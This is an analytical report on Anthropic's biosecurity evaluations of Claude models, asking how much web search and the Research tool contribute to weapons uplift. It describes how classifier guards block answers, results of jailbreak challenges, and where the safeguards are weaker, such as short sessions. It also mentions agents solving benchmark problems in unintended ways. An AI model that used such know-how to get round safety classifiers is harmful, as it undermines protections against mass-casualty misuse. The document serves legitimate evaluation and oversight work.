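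Adding these groups would have cost money, and small groups could have detected only a large effect. If "±" is the standard deviation, detecting an 8-point contribution from web access would take about 40 people per group. Groups of the size Anthropic used would have been large enough to detect a 28-point contribution. It would have been cheaper to publish how often participants opened Research and whether those who used it more wrote better plans, but Anthropic gave no figures on either. These figures would be weak evidence, since heavy users might also differ in skill or effort.

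Both Claude groups had Research, but the Opus 4 group scored 21 points more than the Sonnet 4 group, so access to the tool alone does not explain the Opus 4 result. Some of those 21 points may still depend on the web, because a stronger model may choose better searches and draw more from the pages it reads. The Sonnet 4 group used an older snapshot of the model, which made the gap larger than it would have been with the released version.

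Comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor is even less helpful. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after Deloitte updated the rubric. Anthropic did not state which tools that model's group had, but the model came out in February 2025, before Claude had web search or Research, so the group may have worked without either. If so, the rise from 1.53 to 2.53 reflects both a better model and Claude's new ability to search the web.

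It is also unclear whether the control group's "basic internet resources" included search engines' AI-written summaries. If they did, control participants had some help from a language model, and the trial underestimated Claude's uplift over the 2023 baseline.

In its September 2025 post, Anthropic argued that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck, whereas an advanced model could guide them to reliable information. Research is directly relevant to this argument, which is about selecting reliable information as well as having knowledge. Anthropic cited the trial as support but described the assisted group only as having access to Claude without safeguards. The post did not mention that Research was available, although the system card did.

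### Later trials and their web conditions

Three later trials are useful here, although none compares the same model with and without web access. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described asking experts with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a laboratory.

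| Trial | Participants and time | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acquisition plan | 8–10 per group, up to 2 days | "Basic internet resources" | Also Claude, with Research available |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | PhD-level experts, 4 days | Internet only | Also Opus 4.5; use of search or Research not specified |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Web search without AI summaries | Also several models, and Google's Deep Research once an hour |
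| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 8 weeks | Web with AI tools blocked | Also models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |

#### Experts with four days

The experts who had Opus 4.5 scored 66.8% on average, 1.97 times as much as their control group. Anthropic had preregistered an uplift above 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, as an important signal of growing capability. The Opus 4.5 group's average score was about one percentage point short of a 2-times uplift, and the group averaged 5.8 critical failures. In the equivalent trial of Opus 4, the uplift was 1.82 times with 8.36 failures, and for Sonnet 3.7 it was 1.32 times with 9.57 failures.

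These figures give some indication of how much extra time helps people using ordinary search. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and Anthropic reported that the internet-only group did better with the longer deadline. Dividing the scores by the ratios puts the internet-only scores at about 27% after two days and 34% after four. Participants with Opus 4 scored 49.8% after two days, so doubling the time for internet-only participants closed less than a third of the gap.

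The comparison is only approximate because it is between different people in different rounds. It also involves experts, who know what to search for and can judge what they find. A novice might gain less from two extra days of searching, or might need the extra time more.

Anthropic designed the virology trial for the CBRN-4 threshold. The Opus 4.5 card no longer listed the acquisition-planning trial among the tests for CBRN-3. For Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran only automated tests and no human trials. It judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model on which it had already run human trials. It also said that it now applies protections against non-novel weapons to new frontier models by default, so it had focused on improving its tests for novel weapons.

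This is a sensible way to decide which protections to turn on, but these two cards don't show how much Research helps a novice.

#### Novices with another company's research tool

A study by Zhang and colleagues came closer to Anthropic's web conditions. The researchers worked mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, which Anthropic had also consulted. Participants with models could use Deep Research, Google's counterpart to Claude's Research, but only once an hour, and they were advised to use it judiciously. They could also choose among ordinary chat models, including Claude Opus 4 from partway through the study. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4.

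The main result was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of success of novices with the internet alone, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

The exception was a long virology design task in which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based. The group without models averaged 0.582 and the group with them 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggested that because participants already had the paper, they only had to read the literature, not search for it. If they are right, much of a model's value on this kind of problem comes from helping a novice find the right source, and a research tool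 would be an important part of the risk.

The explanation is plausible, but the task had other problems. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and models sometimes refused to help. The researchers also gave the paper to the people but not to the models, which still had to find suitable literature. A cleaner test would give the paper to a random half of the participants.

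Among participants with access to models, 93.5% used them for research. When asked what had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose information retrieval and 12% chose finding errors. But when the researchers analysed the written answers, correcting major errors seemed to explain the improvement better than gathering information. They used a language model to classify the answers, so this finding needs confirmation, but it suggests that fetching pages may matter less than users think.

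### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In its September post, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This appears to be the trial by Hong and colleagues, which both organisations helped to fund. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

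The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless stand-ins. The researchers set objectives but provided no protocols, so participants had to find out for themselves how to do the work and which supplies to use.

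Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups. The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases and videos, and could read forums but not post in them. The other group could also use AI models with their safety classifiers off. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout, and Claude models produced about a quarter of the text participants generated.

Four of the 77 participants with access to models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

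This result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. Across the whole workflow, more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

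The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model they chose afterwards and estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Both ranges lie below the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as the limit of acceptable uplift, and both include the possibility of no benefit. These results do not prove that Opus 4 was below the threshold, because the study left out several stages of a real project, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

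Participants with access to models made fewer searches than the internet group, so the models replaced some ordinary searching. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For someone learning to handle cells without contaminating them, the written report that Claude's Research tool returns may be a poor substitute for watching another person do it.

An earlier Anthropic pilot, run in 2024, also found no uplift in the laboratory. Eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. All of them did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical know-how may be less of an obstacle than many people believe. The low completion rates in the larger trial are evidence against extending that idea to harder work, although its novices were also better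 at growing cells than the researchers had expected.

### Why a written plan and laboratory work can give different answers

Opus 4 was available in both Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory study, but the first found a large benefit and the second could not confirm any benefit in its main outcome. What the assessors counted partly explains the difference. Novices in the laboratory had to do the work themselves, whereas Deloitte graded text, which a language model can produce directly. A participant in the planning trial could therefore hand in a good paragraph written by Claude without being able to carry out what it described. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this happened in their study, where the answers of people with models often seemed to contain the models' own writing.

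Partial credit widens the difference between how well a plan scores and how well it works. If any mistake in a ten-step procedure ruins the result, a plan with nine correct steps might score 90% but would still fail. Both studies found a milder version of this pattern. Anthropic's participants scored much higher with Claude but still made critical failures, and Hong and colleagues found that people with models got further through the steps but did not finish more often.

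A confident mistake also loses some marks on paper but can waste days in a laboratory, although the person also learns from the failure that something was wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong sequences or supplies for assembling DNA. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks, which gave people in the internet group a chance to discover and fix their mistakes that two days of planning did not offer.

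Some of the differences make the laboratory result less reassuring. Novices often fail to get the best from a model because they don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone outscored novices who used them on most of the question sets where the two were compared. On a molecular biology test, for instance, a model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training in using language models, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, which could help them judge the state of a sample. More practised users, or users of the stronger models released since, might have gained more.

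The studies also covered different parts of the process. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, leaving acquisition and setup out of the trial, while Anthropic's participants had to plan the acquisition. A tool like Research could plausibly help a novice most with the reading needed to work out what a project requires, where to get it and which published method to trust. Of the two, only Anthropic's trial measured that stage, and it did not separate the tool's effect from the model's.

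## Expert questioning and automated tests, with and without search

Nine of the ten biology tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 involved no novices. In two of the nine, specialists questioned the model for days. In the other seven, Anthropic gave the model written questions or long tasks and scored the results. These tests are quicker to run than trials with novices, but someone still has to judge how much of the model's output a novice could use.

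The CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. The system card therefore has no scores for these weapons, with or without search.

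### Which tests allowed search

Anthropic described the model's tools mostly in general terms. It gave the model "search and research tools" for knowledge-based tests and several specialist tools for agentic tests, in which the model works through many steps by itself. Elsewhere it said the agentic tasks included search and bioinformatics tools (programs for analysing biological data). It did not say which tests counted as knowledge-based or whether the search tools were the same products that customers use.

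In the table, the first six tests relate to CBRN-3 and the last three to CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state programmes.

| Test | What it measured | Bar | Opus 4's result | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning by Deloitte | Help with acquiring a biological weapon | No fixed bar; a written judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, with critical errors remaining | Not stated |
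| Two long-form virology tasks | Completing a long design and planning task | Below 50% rules out the risk; above 80% suggests ASL-3 capability | 0.83 and 0.720 over five attempts | Yes, from the general description of agentic tasks |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Answers compared with those of experts | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Yes, from the general description of knowledge tests |
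| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Laboratory questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar | Not stated |
| Evasion of DNA screening | Designing DNA that suppliers' checks would miss | A working design that evades several checks | Partial success only | Not stated |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | General laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three | No |
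| Creative biology | Unusual problems with harmless organisms | None, but a score like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gave weak reassurance | 0.45, against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated |
| Six short computational tasks | Analysis and design with specialist software | Lower and upper bounds set with outside partners | Clearly below the lower bound on four | Yes, as the results imply |
| Questioning about novel weapons | Help for experts with new designs | No fixed bar; a written judgement | Some uplift in at least one place, no overall advance | Not stated |

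The tenth test was the acquisition-planning trial, in which participants could use Research.

LAB-Bench is the only test in the table whose own entry in the card shows whether the model had search. The model did not have it, even though LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about biology. This is a reason not to apply the general statement to every test that looks like a knowledge test. The VCT has a similar format and could have been run with or without search.

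Anthropic published no comparison of the same model with and without search among these tests. It may have made one privately, since it withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive. It did give its complete assessment to its outside testing partners.

### Three days of questioning by Deloitte

Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity held extended conversations with Claude over three days. They tested both the standard model and a helpful-only version to find which obstacles it could help an attacker overcome and where it would fail. They then reported on whether releasing Claude without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

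They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Anthropic's summary of its outside testers' work said that Opus 4 gave more accurate and complete answers on some weapons topics but did poorly on other key parts of the process.

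Of the tests without novices, expert questioning comes closest to how Anthropic thinks misuse would happen, because the specialists could follow up on an answer and push the model where it was weak. But the result is harder to apply to beginners, who would probably get less from the same model.

Anthropic did not disclose whether the specialists had search on. If they did, some of those more complete answers may have come from pages Claude found during the conversation. If they didn't, the increased risk came from the model alone, and blocking search would not have prevented it.

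Deloitte also graded the acquisition-planning trial, wrote the 33 knowledge questions and helped develop the long-form virology tasks. Four of the ten tests therefore depended at least partly on Deloitte's view of which steps matter most, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

### Long tasks scored over five attempts

For the two long-form virology tasks, Claude had to plan how to acquire a virus, including a computer-based design and laboratory instructions. To succeed, it had to get every subtask right. Anthropic had developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the research company Signature Science. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% would count as a sign of it, and anything in between would call for more testing.

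Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.720 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic labelled the first task's scores "max of 5" and the second's "pass@5", so these figures are not averages. It did not define the terms, but "max of 5" usually means the best score among five attempts, and "pass@5" the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

Taking the best of five attempts can raise a score considerably. If a model averages 0.65 on a task, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between attempts, its best score in five will average about 0.82. The reported figure would then exceed the 80% threshold even though a typical attempt falls in the middle zone.

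How much five attempts raise a pass rate depends on how the successes are spread across subtasks. If a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding at every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, so a result of 0.72 corresponds to a *p* of 22%. But if the model always succeeds on 72% of the subtasks and never on the others, five attempts are no better than one, and the single-attempt pass rate is also 72%. Anthropic's published figure is compatible with either case, or with something in between.

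On the creative biology test, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when graded on its best answer to each question from 30 attempts. Anthropic considered the average more faithful for this test because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

The same objection applies to the virology tasks. A beginner with five different plans may be unable to pick the best one. Using the best of five still makes sense when trying to rule out a danger, because if even the best score is low, the model is probably safe. The method is less suitable for the 80% bar, where it makes a model look more capable than a user would usually find it.

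Search could narrow the gap between the average and the best attempt. Someone who can check five answers against published papers is more likely to find the right one, and so is a model that checks its own work online. Anthropic did not test this. Average scores with and without search would be more useful for judging web access than a best-of-five score under a single condition.

Anthropic said that the results increased its concern, but did not say that Opus 4 had passed the 80% bar on the first task. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic added that passing such a bar does not automatically mean a model has crossed the capability threshold. This rule is sensible, but the May 2025 card did not include it.

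Most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the design part of the tasks. A literature search would most obviously supply laboratory instructions, so better searching was perhaps not the main reason for the higher scores. This is weak evidence, since a designer can also draw on public databases.

### Knowledge questions and laboratory troubleshooting

Deloitte wrote 33 questions about specific steps in making biological weapons. Outside experts graded Claude's answers by hand, and Anthropic compared them with answers collected in summer 2024 from people with STEM degrees, people with degrees in the field and people with doctorates in it. The threshold was to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, meaning at least 27. Opus 4 beat them on 17. Chance could easily move a score on 33 questions by five or six, but Opus 4 would still fall short of the threshold.

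Anthropic used the model's performance on its own as a proxy for how well a novice could do with its help. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overstates what a novice could do.

Opus 4 had search and research tools for this test but scored slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a late version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each scored 18. If the older models had no search, this would suggest that web access added little, but Anthropic did not report what tools they had. It also considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. Anthropic did not indicate whether the human experts could look things up, which affects how impressive it is to beat them.

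The VCT consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, many with images. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Opus 4 exceeded the expert average of 22.1%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning it could no longer help rule anything out.

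The experts who averaged 22.1% on the VCT had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI. The test's makers intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Search is therefore unlikely to explain much of a high score, and a model that does well probably has an ability that would remain if Anthropic switched search off.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, thought it was probably a mistake to call the test saturated. The best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left room for improvement. Later results support this view. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4% in 2026. Anthropic also kept using the test. The two sides seem to mean different things by "saturated". Once every new model beats the experts, the test can't be used to clear any of them, even if it can still be used to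 rank them.

LAB-Bench, made by the research organisation FutureHouse, is a public test of general laboratory skills. Anthropic used four parts of it, which cover reading figures, understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. Without search, Opus 4 reached human level on every part except reading figures. This is the clearest evidence in the card that the model could do useful biology using only what it had learned in training, although it may also have learned some of the public questions.

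Search can also change what the protocol questions measure. FutureHouse made them by inserting errors into published protocols for the model to find. Epoch AI pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. A model with search could do the same, so the test would partly measure whether it can find the original.

### When finding the answer counts as a flaw

Anthropic ran into this problem in its tests for novel weapons. It had worked with the AI company Faculty on six short tasks that involved analysing and designing pathogens by computer. The tasks required specialist software, large databases and a lot of debugging. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored clearly below the lower bound on four of them. On one of the other two, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded that bound.

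During the runs, Anthropic noticed some "data leakage". Models could score very high on some tasks by searching the literature, or recalling it from training, instead of doing the analysis. Anthropic considered this a defect because it wanted to know how Claude would handle a pathogen that nobody had studied, and it planned to improve the test.

For CBRN-3, the same behaviour is part of what needs measuring. If an examiner wants to know whether a stranger with a browser can repair an old clock, finding the manufacturer's manual online is the most important part of the result, though it would spoil a test of who could repair a clock that has no manual. CBRN-3 concerns people with basic training, who would be far more likely to copy a known weapon than to invent one. An assistant that finds a published solution and applies it correctly may be more useful to them than one that reasons from scratch.

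The leakage is the only finding in the biology section of the May 2025 card that directly links searching the literature to a high score, and it is thin evidence. Anthropic called the amount of leakage small and did not separate searching from recall. The difference matters for safeguards because blocking search would not stop the model from recalling an answer. Finding an answer to a narrow computing task also does not mean that the model could guide a beginner through months of work, or that the beginner would have failed to find the same paper alone.

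Anthropic and Faculty's specialists had studied many of the transcripts by hand, so they could probably have counted how often a high score followed a search. Rerunning the same tasks without search would also have helped, since a drop in scores would have suggested that the high scores came from the web rather than from recall or real analysis.

Anthropic did something similar outside biology in March 2026, when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. An improved check had flagged 11 problems that a group of cooperating agents solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Eleven problems are too few to generalise from, but the exercise compared the same system with and without particular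 pages, which the biology tasks did not do.

The leakage also makes later results harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 passed the lower bound on three of the six computational tasks, and Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass it on all six. Anthropic did not mention leakage in its account of either result, so a reader cannot tell whether Opus 4.6 was better at analysing pathogens or at finding papers that contained the answers.

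### Epoch AI's assessment of the evidence

Soon after Opus 4 launched, Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. It concluded that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

These two conclusions are compatible because the policy required Anthropic to rule out the danger before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic could not do that when the model scored high, even though the tests were too weak to prove it dangerous.

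Much of Epoch AI's criticism concerned information that Anthropic did not publish. Outsiders cannot see most of the questions or grading rubrics, so they have to trust the results, and a company may have an incentive to test too little or report results that are too low. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy prevents the spread of dangerous information, but it did not think this could explain every omission, such as the missing range of possible scores in the planning trial.

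It also suggested a meaning for that trial's undefined "raw uplift". If the term means the gain divided by the assisted group's score, a fivefold uplift equals a raw uplift of 0.8, since (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. This would explain why Anthropic gave the two figures as alternatives. It would also mean that the participants could not have reached either threshold.

Sceptics of AI-enabled weapons also argue that the real obstacles are hands-on skill, which people acquire only through practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Written tests measure neither, and Epoch AI thought the tests did not fully answer this objection. However, it suspected that the sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and noted that some people already have access to laboratories. If the sceptics are right, adding search to a model should matter less than the written tests suggest, because a web page cannot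 supply practice or equipment.

Anthropic's case is weakest on its decision about Sonnet 4. Uncertainty supports extra caution, so poor tests did little to weaken the decision on Opus 4. But Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for ASL-2, which required confidence that the model was below the threshold. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, it beat the experts on the VCT, and it scored the same 17 as Opus 4 on the knowledge questions. None of these results ruled out the danger on its own, so the clearance depended heavily on Deloitte's judgement and the small planning trial.

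Epoch AI's article includes no reply from Anthropic, but it credits the company with publishing more than its competitors. Anthropic reported ten biology tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and none of the other companies set a clear threshold for each test.

### Search in the later system cards

Anthropic repeated in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that it gave the model search and research tools for knowledge-based tests. There were fewer tests to which this statement could apply than before.

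| Model | What Anthropic disclosed about search | Long-form virology tasks | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Search for knowledge tests, none for LAB-Bench | 0.83 and 0.720 | Above 22.1% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The same | 0.845 and 0.912 | 47.7% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Search for knowledge tests; LAB-Bench dropped from the weapons tests | 0.79 and 0.90 | 48.3% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Not stated for the tests on known weapons; no internet for one test on novel weapons | 0.77 and 0.89 | 47.0% |

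Anthropic listed the 33 knowledge questions among its tests of Opus 4.5 but reported no result for them. By Opus 4.6 it had removed them, along with LAB-Bench and other tests that no longer helped in either direction. Neither model therefore has a published score on the test that Anthropic had most clearly run with search. The Opus 4.5 card did still report results for LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had run without search, and the model again exceeded human level on everything but the figures.

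On the remaining tests for known weapons, scores no longer rose consistently after Opus 4.5, perhaps because the tests had become too easy. Anthropic did not mention search when it described these tests for Opus 4.8, but it said it had not changed how it ran them, so the earlier search arrangements presumably continued. It also found that its grading script had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview on the DNA-screening test, which is one reason not to read much into small differences between models.

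#### What later experts noticed

Experts also questioned Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with more attention to novel weapons. A bioengineering specialist who spent two days with Opus 4.5 found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that seemed credible. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic assembled a panel of more than a dozen experts, who generally agreed that the model increased the speed and breadth of research and was particularly good at summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly. It was less able to offer new insights or distinguish promising ideas from implausible ones.

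These strengths and weaknesses matter more for known weapons than the panel's brief might suggest. Someone copying published work needs good summaries more than original ideas. But the experts found that Opus 4.6 was overconfident and invented citations, both of which would mislead a beginner. Retrieving real pages should make invented citations less likely, but Anthropic did not specify whether the panel used search, so it is unclear whether they appeared despite web access or for lack of it.

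Anthropic was more explicit about a human trial of Opus 4.6. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. One group used Claude's ordinary chat product, with web search and extended thinking available, while the other had only the internet. The group with Claude scored about twice as high, although the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. As in the acquisition-planning trial, the results cannot show how much the search tool contributed and how much the model did.

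#### One model under several conditions

Anthropic used unpublished data to avoid leakage in its newer tests for novel weapons, which it ran on Opus 4.8. In one test, the model had no internet access and had to predict which altered versions of a viral shell, of a kind with therapeutic uses, would still assemble properly.

This test also shows that Anthropic can run the same model with different resources. Scores run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 using only its own knowledge and 0.831 with a ready-made protein model. When Anthropic instead gave it two public datasets and told it to train its own protein model, the score fell to 0.746. Anthropic took the poor results with some of the public data as a sign that models struggle with open-ended work. The web poses a similar problem on a much larger scale because a model has to choose which material to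 trust, so more access may not always improve its answers.

This test was meant to exclude published answers, so adding a condition with internet access would not have suited it. Such a condition would suit the tests for known weapons. None of the weapons tests in the cards for Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 has published scores for the same model both with and without search. Anthropic does distinguish between these conditions elsewhere, labeling Opus 4.6's score of 53.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as a result "with tools".

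Such a comparison is less likely for the newest models. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model could replace or greatly accelerate expert researchers. Its leading public models now get the protections against known weapons by default, so measuring how much search helps a beginner would no longer change which protections a model receives. It could still help Anthropic decide whether search itself needs tighter limits.

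## Tests of the safeguards, and whether they cover material from the web

The missing measurement of what search adds would matter less if Anthropic's safeguards blocked dangerous answers whether Claude recalled the information or found it online. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models under ASL-3 may already meet the threshold for known weapons, though it was highly uncertain. Its low estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on the classifier guards, which back up the models' training to refuse harmful requests.

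### How the classifier guards work

The guards are language models that classify text instead of holding conversations. To train the ones that protect Opus 4, Anthropic wrote a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing three categories of use: prohibited, clearly permitted, and borderline uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to making a weapon. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained the guards on them to block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones through.

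Anthropic researchers developed the method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues explained in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that developers can change what the classifiers block by editing the written rules, called a constitution, and generating new examples. Their sample constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted topics, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

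The original system had two guards. One checked the input before Claude answered. The other scored the answer as Claude wrote it, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system stopped the answer. For example, if the limit were 0.5, an answer might score 0.02 through two harmless sentences and rise to 0.6 in the third, so the user would see the first two sentences and part of the third. A lower limit would stop the answer earlier but would also cut off more harmless answers.

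In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model with guards refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The guards also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its safeguards covered only biological weapons, and the company was considering extending them to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has since built a separate real-time classifier for nuclear questions. Anthropic tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

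### Why the guards target sustained guidance

The most important design choice for web search is that the guards target the sustained guidance Anthropic expects a non-expert to need. They are not aimed at single, commonly available facts, though they often block those too.

Sharma and colleagues argued that non-experts would need more than a little help from a model. Non-experts usually can't check scientific claims themselves, so they need reliably accurate answers. They also need detailed, specific answers to most of the questions that come up during a project. Someone trying to misuse a guarded model would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact.

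Anthropic focused on making such jailbreaks rare. In its safeguards report, it expected effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. It took the ASL-3 standard to require significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and did not promise to stop every misuse. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly.

Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs relatively little guidance or takes a different approach from those the company studied. It considered both cases less likely. It added that the safeguards are also meant to block brief help, and that most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In February 2026 it repeated the assumption and again said it was less confident about short interactions.

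Research weakens each of the three reasons to some extent. A cited report gives a non-expert a way to check some claims, covers many questions in one request, and can draw specific details from the pages it cites. Research therefore makes the short-session case more plausible than it would be for a chatbot without search. One report is still not sufficient for a weapon. People with Research in the acquisition-planning trial made critical errors, and a report cannot answer new questions when laboratory work goes wrong.

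Anthropic promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access, the assumption that Research most calls into question. It did not discuss Research in that context in either the May 2025 safeguards report or its February 2026 assessment of known weapons.

### What the tests found

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran several automated tests on the safeguards it was preparing to deploy. It counted a question as blocked if the safeguards stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

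| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 72.3% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of related knowledge | 64.6% |
| About 10,000 jailbreak attempts based on 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks on an early version of the guards | 98.3% |

Anthropic did not expect its safeguards to block every question in the VCT or WMDP because both tests leave out the questions most directly related to making a weapon. WMDP uses stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and the VCT excludes some clearly hazardous information. Blocking every question in them would therefore block a lot of legitimate science.

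The figures are high for tests that leave out the main targets. The safeguards might often block a virologist asking for help with a failed experiment, so the 100% result on the internal trial may partly reflect broad blocking. Anthropic also did not report how many prompts the 100% result covers.

Anthropic described the internal trial only as one about planning an attack. If this was the acquisition-planning trial, in which participants could use Research, some of the prompts may have come from sessions with web access. But it reported blocking prompts and answers and did not mention the pages Claude had read.

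The Opus 4 system card reports a broader test, in which Anthropic sent its models tens of thousands of requests that clearly broke its rules, on subjects ranging from weapons to hate speech. Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time, or 98.76% with ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts.

Overall, harmful responses fell only from 1.57% to 1.24%, or by about a fifth, but the rest concerned subjects outside the guards' scope. However, each test consisted of one prompt and one response. In longer conversations, which are closer to the attacks Anthropic has in mind, models sometimes gave answers that were not clearly harmless. Anthropic did not say how often this happened, and it did not mention search in either kind of test.

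People also tried to defeat the safeguards in a public challenge. Only four of the 339 who got past the first question got past all eight. The challenge used earlier safeguards that covered chemical weapons. Anthropic warned that the deployed versions might be weaker because they were smaller and it had set them to block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic pays outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it reported that more than 100 researchers were active each month. They receive eight harmful biology questions and access to a model through a developer account. Anthropic does not mention giving them web search or the Research feature. Its main continuing test of the safeguards therefore appears to cover questions typed to a model rather than material from the web, although a jailbreak found this way may also expose a weakness in other products.

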